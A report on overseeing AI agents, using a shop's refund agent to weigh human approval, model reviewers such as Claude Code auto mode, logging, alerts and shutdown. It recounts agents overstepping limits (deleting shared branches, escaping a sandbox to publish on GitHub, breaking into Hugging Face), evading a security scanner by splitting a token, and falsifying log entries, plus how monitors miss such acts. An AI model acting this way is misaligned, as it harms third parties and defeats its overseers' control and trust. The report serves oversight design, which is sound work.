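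Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, a third said they had become less careful over time. In the same group, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Someone checking all of the refund agent's payments and emails would face similarly frequent requests, one every 18 seconds.

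The same people say they save their attention for requests that look dangerous. 76.6% check more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only if harmful requests look dangerous. These are also self-reports, and the programmers who were confident in defective code give us reason to doubt them.

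Some approval requests don't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports the study examined, 105 involved user review. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the action's effect clear. These reports can't show how common the two problems are, but they suggest that the problems are connected and that people who get hundreds of uninformative requests eventually stop looking at them.

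*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that overseeing agents weakens the skills needed to oversee them. A refund clerk who only approves an agent's proposals may gradually forget how to investigate a claim. That seems plausible over years, but neither the short experiments nor the seven months of code reviews can show it.

### Which changes to the request help?

Designers have proposed many ways to improve approval. Few have direct experimental support.

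| Change | What researchers have measured | What they haven't shown |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer information | Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 32.5% when people saw the arguments, restrictions and log | That a statement of the consequence helps further |
| Fewer requests | Cutting requests from 18 to ten did not raise the share of unwanted actions blocked | Whether it helps over a full working day |
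| More time | People who fixed hidden defects spent longer on the task | Whether making reviewers wait improves their decisions |
| Planted test cases | Catching was more common straight after a visible failure | Whether regular tests keep reviewers alert |
| Standing rules | People who wrote their own rules blocked less | Whether stricter or better-explained rules would work |

Giving people clearer information has the best support, and many products could improve on this. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, most approval requests in production show a raw command on a single line. But reading more takes effort. In the experiment with four versions of the request, people who got the log or the consequence display reported a workload more than 50% higher than people who saw the short description. Salerno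 and colleagues also recommend showing whether an action can be undone, which would be easy to add, but they didn't test it.

The case for fewer requests rests mostly on models of fatigue. Yan's participants spent about 11 minutes on the whole study, which is hardly long enough to get tired. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated longer sessions in which each request made the next approval more likely. The best policy depended on how much fatigue was assumed, and the researchers concluded that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* similarly finds that if reviewers tire, sending them every action is less safe than sending them only some. So the shop should remove requests that don't need a decision, but neither result gives it a safe number of approvals per day.

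A slow decision can be a sign of careful checking or of a badly organised screen. Programmers took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the difference may be the time it took to repair the code. In the approval experiment, people using the consequence display decided faster than those using the log and approved fewer unsafe actions. A compulsory 30-second wait might not make the refund reviewer check more carefully.

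Planted test cases measure the catch rate directly, so they are useful even if they don't make reviewers more alert. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends sending reviewers some deliberately wrong proposals and blocking them before they take effect. If the shop planted 50 wrong refunds and its reviewers caught 35, it would estimate a catch rate of 70%. That estimate would still be imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%.

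It is unclear whether tests also improve attention. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects on the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If seeing a failure makes people careful for only one task, the shop would have to plant tests very often. Overall, catch rates were almost the same before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). Feedback may help more. The programmers saw their results halfway through, and their catch rate rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of this rise, since the study had no comparison group without feedback.

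Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because a system that warns its users looks well protected. They recommend warnings that interrupt the task and are easy to check. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, but have not tested either measure.

### Do experienced users stop overseeing, or start monitoring?

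Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent. A more pessimistic explanation is that they get bored and stop checking.

The interruptions suggest that experienced users still oversee the agent to some extent. But both trends are averages across many people, so the users who turned off approvals may not be the ones who interrupt more. Those who stay for hundreds of sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. Manual approval is Claude Code's default setting, so some of the shift away from it may come from people discovering that they can turn it off.

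In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents as they work, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. These add up to more than 100%, so some people must do both, presumably depending on the task. In interviews, practitioners described paying less attention when the agent had been reliable or a deadline was close.

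The number of times people interrupt an agent doesn't show how well they monitor it. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

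There is less evidence on whether people who monitor agents can prevent harm. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well users corrected them. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people watched recordings of an agent using manipulative websites. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

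A fair test would plant harmful actions in the sessions of experienced users and count how many they stopped in time.

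## Can a model review actions in a person's place?

Several coding tools now have a second AI model approve or block an agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. The best-documented case is auto mode in Claude Code, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 and began making the default in August. In Anthropic's tests, it stops many more dangerous commands than distracted users do. Independent researchers have found that it mostly misses some kinds of harm, and no reviewing model can give consent on a person's behalf.

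### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens when the agent proposes an action:

1. **Allow rules come first.** Actions that can't change anything, such as searching the code, go ahead. So do actions the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.
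2. **Edits inside the project go ahead.** Programmers can inspect these later with version control.
3. **A fast classifier checks everything else.** This includes shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. A language model gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. **The model reasons about whatever the fast check flagged.** It receives the same information but works through the case before deciding, which clears most of the false alarms.

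An organisation can add fixed rules around this process. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a rule that blocks them before they reach the classifier. Other rules always send an action to a person, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example through a claim that the user had already approved something. It leaves out tool results because prompt injections usually arrive in them. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. When Anthropic included both explanations and tool results, the classifier missed more overreaching actions. It missed the fewest when it received only tool calls, but it then blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

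This design suits coding better than refunds. The refund agent gets the ticket, the order's price, the courier's status and the refund policy from tool results, so a reviewer built the same way would see none of them and couldn't tell that a $600 refund on a $60 order was wrong. The shop's software could look up the price and any earlier refunds itself and pass them to the reviewer. Anthropic has since done something similar for code by giving the classifier the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work.

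### What it is meant to stop

The default policy has more than twenty rules about what to block. Anthropic adapted these examples from its log of incidents inside the company:

| What the user wanted | What the agent tried | Why the classifier should block it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code) | Delete matching branches on the shared server | The user may have meant only local copies |
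| Cancel "my job" | Delete the job with the closest name | It might be someone else's |
| Finish a task after a login error | Search the computer for other access tokens | Those tokens may be for other work |
| Debug a script | Post it to an outside code-sharing site | It may be confidential |
| Deploy software | Try again with a safety check turned off | It could damage systems that others use |

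Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three more incidents that the classifier prevented. In the first, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control. In the second, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, an agent tried to publish a report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

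In each of these examples, the agent was trying to help and no attacker was involved. Whether its action was acceptable depended on what the user had meant.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| Test | Actions | Fast check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from staff sessions, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
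| Synthetic attempts to steal data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use but also the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier could treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, which the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to fix this, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

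Suppose the shop used a reviewer with these error rates on all 300 writes the refund agent makes each hour, and one write in 1,000 was dangerous. The reviewer would wrongly block about 1.2 writes an hour. It would miss about 1.2 of the roughly 7.2 dangerous writes each day, or between 0.6 and 2.2 if the true miss rate is between 9% and 30%.

These rates come from coding work, so they may not apply to other kinds of work. A deletion command looks dangerous to anyone who knows programming, but a fraudulent refund may look exactly like a legitimate one.

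### When a refusal reaches a person

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the run if it is unattended.

These limits suit a long coding session with a programmer nearby. The refund agent makes only three writes per run, so it would rarely reach three refusals in a row and almost never 20. If the reviewer blocked one refund and the agent moved on, no employee would hear about it. The shop should therefore send every blocked refund to its approval queue. It should also count refusals across runs, because 40 tickets with one refusal each could be the first sign of a shared fault.

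At the rates above, the reviewer would block about 35 writes a day, six of them dangerous. At 90 seconds each, a person could check them all in under an hour. About one request in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000, which gives the person a much better reason to pay attention. But the person wouldn't see dangerous writes that the reviewer allows, so someone would still need to check a sample of the allowed writes.

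A person who receives a refusal also needs a way to overrule it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user can approve a blocked action for one retry. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this approval covers only that action, and that the reviewing model also checks the retry. The model can refuse again if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. The shop might want a similar policy that lets a clerk release a blocked $150 refund but not a blocked export of customer records.

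### Does a model catch more than a person?

Anthropic compared human reviewers with a classifier. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' refusal rate dropped from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't fall.

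The people in the approval experiments described earlier refused between a third and three-quarters of unwanted actions. They knew that judging actions was their task, whereas Anthropic's testers were busy coding on projects that weren't their own. A programmer whose own live database was at risk might be more careful. A reviewer that blocked every command would also have scored 100% on Anthropic's test, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in it.

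The results suggest that a distracted person will catch few of the dangerous commands that a model misses. Testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 it allowed (5%). Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose which mode to use, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

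People may be more useful earlier, reviewing an agent's plans or instructions rather than each action. Claude Code's users now approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Many of those rejections are probably about preferences, not safety, but they show that people read the plans. The shop could have a manager approve changes to the refund agent's instructions and have a model review most individual API calls.

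### Harder tests

Auto mode did much worse when independent researchers gave it deliberately vague requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 253 actions by agents whose users had made their goal clear but not its scope or risk. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which auto mode never sends to its classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier did evaluate, it let through 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

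Ji and colleagues regard their test as covering a different workload from Anthropic's, not as contradicting its 17% figure. They ran the test in April, before some of Anthropic's improvements. Still, it shows how much the error rates depend on how clear the request is. If the shop's instructions were equally vague, a false-block rate of 31.9% would stop about 96 valid writes an hour.

A reviewer can also fail because it lacks information it needs. The command "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several reviewers on coding tasks where an obvious approach could cause harm. Across 682 tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% without approval and in 14.8% with auto mode. In a second set of 102 tasks, where the harm was inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the rates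 were 71.6% and 62.7%. These results don't measure exactly what Anthropic's customers get, because an OpenAI model served as the classifier and the runs without approval used different software around the agent.

Wu and colleagues then built a system that runs each command in an isolated environment, reports what changed to a reviewing model, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects the command. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with this system, keeping the same reviewing model, harm in the second set fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Stricter review wouldn't have achieved this. A reviewer given the whole conversation but no report of the effects blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the tasks. In Wu and colleagues' own software, the reviewer that received the report blocked 1.0%.

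The closest the shop can get to testing a refund is to give the reviewer the result of a dry run. It can't pay the refund and then restore the money, because the payment happens in another company's system.

Tests with deliberate attacks gave better results, though Anthropic arranged them. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs, another outside company, then tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the attempts succeeded.

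That second result is weak evidence about the classifier itself, because even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks on the latest models succeeded on average. Repeating 72 scenarios also provides less evidence than running 720 different ones would. If each scenario counts once, a true success rate of up to about 4% is still plausible. Willison (2026), a programmer who has predicted a major security disaster for coding agents, said he would like more independent confirmation.

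### OpenAI's and Cursor's reviewers

OpenAI and the coding company Cursor both call their model reviewers Auto-review. OpenAI's applies mainly when an action would take an agent outside its *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use at OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven, and only three of the refusals reached the user.

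Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides, so it can check what a script would do. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. They tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from normal work and on invented dangerous ones. They also ran cases several times, because a reviewer that allows the same action six times and blocks it four times usually has unclear instructions. The shop could easily run the same repeated test on its own reviewer.

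| | Claude Code auto mode | OpenAI Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer receives | User messages, tool calls and some facts about the project | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and results | The action in context, and any project files it opens |
| What it blocks | 0.4% of ordinary actions | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
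| Published miss rate for overreach | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases | None |
| When repeated refusals stop the agent | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or ten of the last 50 reviews | Not stated |

The percentages don't show which product is safest, because each company used its own cases and its own definition of a dangerous action. Trębacz and colleagues also measured usability on actions that users had approved, so a refusal counts against the reviewer even if the user was wrong to approve the action. They caution that the system doesn't guarantee security, and that a model hiding its aims could make a request that looks harmless.

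### Speed, blind spots and consent

In Wu and colleagues' tests, a model reviewer typically took about three seconds per decision and cost about two cents per task. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, the model catches 83% of them, and each false block costs $20 in goodwill. Reviewing a refund then costs about ten cents in total, so review breaks even on refunds of about $12, compared with $135 when a person does it. The shop could afford to have a model check nearly every refund, provided the catch rate measured on code also holds for refunds.

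A model may not be able to replace a human reviewer, especially if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. In the earlier example, a misread policy cost the shop $6,000 in an hour. A reviewer that missed 17% of the errors, independently of why the agent made them, would let through about $1,000 of that loss. A reviewer that misread the policy in the same way could let through all of it. Using another company's model as the reviewer might reduce this risk, but none of these tests compared reviewers from the agent's company with reviewers from a different one. Fixed limits on amounts don't depend on how either model reads the policy.

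The harder problem for a reviewing model is working out whether someone with the authority to approve an action has done so. Coding tools generally assume that this person is the user. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call it was given when the instruction came from the user. OpenAI's reviewer also approves some risky actions if the user explicitly requests them. Anthropic makes an exception for sending code or secrets outside the organisation, which its classifier should never approve.

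A reviewer can reasonably defer to the user when the user is a programmer working on her own project, but the refund agent's user is a customer asking for money. If the shop gave the reviewer the ticket as the user's message, the reviewer could treat "please refund me $600" as permission to pay. The reviewer's instructions should instead define the shop's policy and staff as the source of authority, and a ticket as a claim to check.

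Some programmers who rely on auto mode still keep some decisions for themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches to manual approval and reads each comment before it goes out. For the refund agent, the closest equivalent to these comments is an email that departs from the shop's template.

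### Does model review count as human oversight?

Review by a model does not by itself satisfy the AI Act, which requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee a high-risk system. If a shop replaced the recruiter who checks its applicant-screening agent with a second model, it would lose that human oversight, even though the second model would add a safeguard.

An arrangement that includes model review could still comply. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides pay rises. The people overseeing it might check that its results stay within a set level of parity, without examining each decision. By the same reasoning, a model could review every rejection the screening agent proposes while a recruiter monitors the results and can overrule or stop either model. She would also need to see a sample of the rejections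 the reviewing model allowed, because the ones it blocked would not show her an unfair pattern that both models had missed.

Other rules are stricter. Under the GDPR, a decision that one model makes and another approves is still, on a natural reading, based solely on automated processing. Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies also require a person to do the review for some high-stakes uses. The shop can probably let a model approve routine refunds alone, but if a model refuses a refund and a second model agrees, the customer keeps any right they have to reach a person.

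## How are running agents monitored and stopped?

Some harmful actions will get past any reviewer, human or model, so a deployer also has to notice when a running agent goes wrong and be able to stop it. Even large AI companies find this hard. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent three days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took another week to discover that the agents were its own.

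Stopping an agent doesn't stop everything it has started. The payment processor may still complete a refund request it received a second before the stop, and an access token may work for another hour.

### What a log needs to contain

Suppose a customer's bank statement shows two refunds for one $60 order, and the shop wants to know why. An employee would have to reconstruct both runs from records like these:

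| What to record | In the refund example | What it helps the employee find out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's identity | The refund agent, with the versions of its model, prompt and refund policy | Whether the agent has changed since |
| Who or what started the run | A webhook for one particular ticket | Whether any employee asked for the refund |
| The authority used | The credential's name and scope, but never the key itself | Whether the agent had permission |
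| The arguments | The order number, the amount and the card | What the agent asked the processor to do |
| The result | The processor's refund number, or a timeout | Whether the money moved |
| Approvals | The approver, the time and the hash of the call, or the rule that let it through | Who agreed, and to what |
| A trace identifier | The same random string on every entry | Which entries belong to the same run |

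The trace identifier matters because the help desk has the ticket, while the approval gate and the payment processor keep their own records. Podala Narasimha recommends linking the original request, the model's calls, the tool calls, the resulting action and any approval in a single trace. The shop's software can create the identifier when a ticket arrives and attach it to everything that follows. Many payment processors let a merchant store its own reference with a refund, so the identifier can appear in their records too.

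In Podala Narasimha's design, an access token names both the agent and the person it is acting for, and the service allows only actions that both are permitted to take. If a clerk with a $200 limit asks the refund agent for a $2,000 refund, the service refuses, even if the agent could issue that refund on its own. When a webhook starts the run, there is no employee to name, and the log should record that.

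Shared credentials make agents hard to tell apart. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July attack, many of its research agents used the same credential for Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages. The names agents use can also mislead investigators. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI for the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They first thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project, but on their third visit they learned that the agents were using it as a name for one of themselves.

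The agent also shouldn't be able to alter its own log. METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the falsification it saw was small in scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but the two findings may concern different records. The shop can avoid this problem by having its gateway log each request as it sends it, and comparing those entries with the processor's list of refunds.

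### Who can follow a run

A shared identifier would also help other companies investigate. Anthropic can't reliably join separate API requests into one session, so it might see a suspicious tool call without knowing that it is the fortieth in a series. The payment processor could notice a sudden rise in refunds but couldn't check them against the tickets. If the shop sent both companies the same identifier, each could find its own part of a run, but not the whole run.

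*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen existing information gaps between model providers, the companies that build systems on their models, and deployers. It also argues that occasional checks don't equip regulators to oversee agents effectively or intervene in their actions. A regulator investigating the double refund would probably have to ask the shop for its logs.

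Identifiers work only if the agent uses its own credentials. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the attack ended, that it did not know which model had powered the agents.

### Which alerts are useful

Alerts on spending and volume are the easiest to set up. The refund agent normally pays 100 refunds an hour. If tickets arrive at random, an alert at 110 refunds would go off about four times a day by chance, and staff would soon ignore it. An alert at 130 would go off by chance about once every two or three weeks. Real tickets also come in bursts, for example after a holiday, so the shop should raise the threshold on days when it expects a burst.

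Like the hourly limit described earlier, these alerts miss faults that leave the totals unchanged, such as a misread policy. The shop could catch some of these faults by, for example, setting an alert on the share of refunds that go to customers whose parcels the courier has marked as delivered.

The count of refusals across runs, recommended earlier, can also trigger an alert. A sudden rise may mean the agent is trying something new or someone is attacking it. A sudden fall to zero is also worth investigating, because the gate may have stopped checking.

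Some sequences of calls are suspicious even when the totals look normal. The refund agent should never pay before it has read the order, or email a customer about a refund that the processor hasn't confirmed. Fixed rules can detect both errors. They are less useful for an agent that does a different task each time, since nobody can list the right order of steps beforehand.

### OpenAI's monitor for sequences of actions

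OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a monitor for this harder case. OpenAI had given some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods, then paused access because the model kept finding ways around restrictions. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, which kept the whole token hidden from the scanner. Its comments to the user openly described this as a way around the scanner.

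OpenAI turned such failures into tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole run so far for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but gave no miss rate. One miss is hard to call minor, because the model ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out.

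OpenAI hadn't observed any serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. This is encouraging, but the monitor is one of the main ways OpenAI would detect circumvention, so OpenAI might not know about a serious case that the monitor missed.

For the refund agent, a monitor like this would need to compare runs, since each one contains only eight calls.

### Five ways to intervene

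The shop can intervene in the refund agent's work with increasing force:

| Intervention | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | The agent's next step | Requests already sent, and new runs unless the shop pauses those too |
| Lower the limits | Calls above the new limit | Smaller calls, and calls the gate has already released |
| Open a circuit breaker | Every further call of one kind | Other kinds of call, and jobs already in the third-party service's queue |
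| Revoke credentials | New requests that use them, sometimes after a delay | Tokens that remain valid until they expire, and other credentials the agent has obtained |
| Shut down the agent | The agent's own program | Subagents with their own credentials, and jobs queued elsewhere |

A pause costs little, so the shop can use one on fairly weak evidence. Pausing the refund agent for 30 minutes to investigate an alert makes about 50 customers wait, which costs $25 at the earlier example's rate of $0.50 each in goodwill. If the agent was getting every refund wrong, the pause saves $3,000, so pausing is worthwhile if at least one alert in 120 is genuine. When the agent resumes, the software should release the waiting tickets gradually, or the backlog could set off the volume alert.

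Lowering the limits lets the agent keep handling simple cases. But if the shop lowers the approval threshold from $107 to $20, most refunds will need a person's approval. Reviewing 100 refunds at 90 seconds each takes two and a half hours, so the shop would need three reviewers to keep up.

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically halts further actions once a limit or failure count is reached. It works even when no employee is watching. Firms that trade securities by computer use similar automatic stops. Programmers usually use breakers to stop sending requests to a service that has failed. After a while, the breaker lets a test request through and allows normal requests to resume if the test succeeds. This automatic restart is unsuitable for a faulty refund agent, because the processor would accept a wrong refund just as it would a right one. An employee should decide when the agent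 can start issuing refunds again.

The shop's breaker must also count across runs, since each run normally pays only one refund. If it counts only technical errors, it won't trip when the processor completes wrong refunds.

How quickly revocation works depends on the type of credential. Some services look up each token when they receive it, so a revoked token stops working at once. Others accept any unexpired token with a valid signature. If the shop revokes a one-hour token of this kind after five minutes, the agent could still pay $5,500 in refunds before the token expires. With a five-minute token, it could pay no more than $500. Podala Narasimha recommends tokens that are short-lived and work with only one service. The shop's employees should also have their own credentials, or revoking the agent's access will stop them from issuing refunds too.

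An agent that has delegated work is harder to shut down. Suppose the shop replaces the refund agent with an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides up a task, and two *subagents*, which handle the payments and the emails. If an employee shuts down only the orchestrator, the payment subagent may still have a working key and a list of refunds to pay. The shop could give the subagents credentials that stop working when the orchestrator's do, and log which agent started which. During a shutdown, it also has to turn off the webhook and anything that restarts the program automatically.

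The shop doesn't have to try these measures in order. If money is leaving quickly, it should revoke the agent's credentials first and investigate afterwards.

### Stopping in a safe state

Suppose an employee stops the refund agent just after the processor pays a $60 refund, but before the agent updates the customer's record or emails her. If the customer writes again, a new run could see no refund on her record and pay her a second time. If there are 100 runs an hour and each spends three seconds between the payment and the update, those gaps total 300 seconds. A stop at a random moment therefore has about a one in twelve chance of leaving a customer's record in this state.

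The AI Act requires the stop control of a high-risk system to halt it in a safe state. For the refund agent, a simple approach is to write "refund pending" on the record before sending the payment. If the agent stops before the refund is finished, anyone who reads the record, including a new run of the agent, can see that a refund was in progress.

Ordinary software, not the model, should then finish or undo the incomplete work. It can look for pending refunds and query the processor about each one, using the idempotency key it saved. If the processor has paid the refund, the software updates the record. If not, it gives the ticket to an employee. If the processor doesn't respond, the refund stays pending and the software tries again later.

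The software should update the record even if the refund was a mistake, because the record should show what happened. But it shouldn't send the email automatically, because that might mislead the customer into thinking she was owed the money.

Stopping an agent immediately isn't always safe. If an agent is moving a database and has turned off the old copy but not yet turned on the new one, stopping it then leaves the company's website offline. The designer has to decide in advance which steps the software must complete or reverse before it halts.

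### Undoing what the agent did

A *compensating action* is a new action that offsets an earlier one, though it may not restore the original situation. For example, the shop can put an old address back on a customer's record, but it can't recover a parcel it has already sent to the wrong address.

Some payment processors let a shop cancel a refund before they send it to the bank. After that, the shop would usually have to ask the customer to return the money or agree to a new charge. Many customers would do so, especially if they had received two refunds for one order, but a fraudster would not.

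An email is harder to undo because the recipient's email provider has a copy that the shop can't control. The shop can send a correction, which may be enough if the first email gave the wrong amount, but it doesn't help a customer whose address the agent sent to a stranger. A delay before sending would help more. If the shop held every email for ten minutes, about 17 would still be unsent when someone stopped the agent.

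During a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, OpenAI told its long-running model to post its results only on the company's Slack. The competition's instructions were to post results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then published its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

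If the shop reverses every refund from an hour when the agent made mistakes, it will take money back from any customers who were owed it. The shop should instead use the log to work out which refunds were wrong, and an employee, rather than the agent, should approve the reversals.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face responded

The July attack is a severe test of these measures. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It was also both the model provider and the deployer, so it had access to far more information than an ordinary shop would. Its report gives this account:

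| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network | Staff traced the activity to a security evaluation and decided not to stop it |
| 4 to 5 July | The agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable | Took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 to 8 July | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory again | Had resumed its security evaluations on 7 July |
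| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual API calls involving Artifactory | Began an investigation |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the attack | Told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |
| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI found another version of the model still running | Shut down the model family by 23 July and the extra version on 29 July |

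The first failure was in the response to warning signs. Two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff knew that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. They let the evaluation continue, and the company's incident response leaders didn't yet understand the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

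OpenAI has since made pausing the default when staff are unsure. Its monitors now check the models' reasoning as well as their actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds. The refund agent could pay $6,000 in wrong refunds during that hour, so the shop should pause it before investigating an alert.

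OpenAI claims that its new monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response or planned fixes, so it doesn't independently verify the claim.

Revoking the agents' credentials on 5 July didn't keep them out for long. OpenAI had fixed one flaw in Artifactory, but the agents found others. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made. A day earlier, agents running on a different model had found an Artifactory signing key among files left from the attack and used it to issue themselves new administrator tokens. To cut off an agent like this, a company has to revoke the credentials the agent was given, delete every account the agent created, and replace the signing keys.

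The agents also kept working after the alert on 19 July. In less than five hours, they read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a storage service, took control of an underlying server, and created another administrator account. An alert limits damage only if a person or software acts on it quickly.

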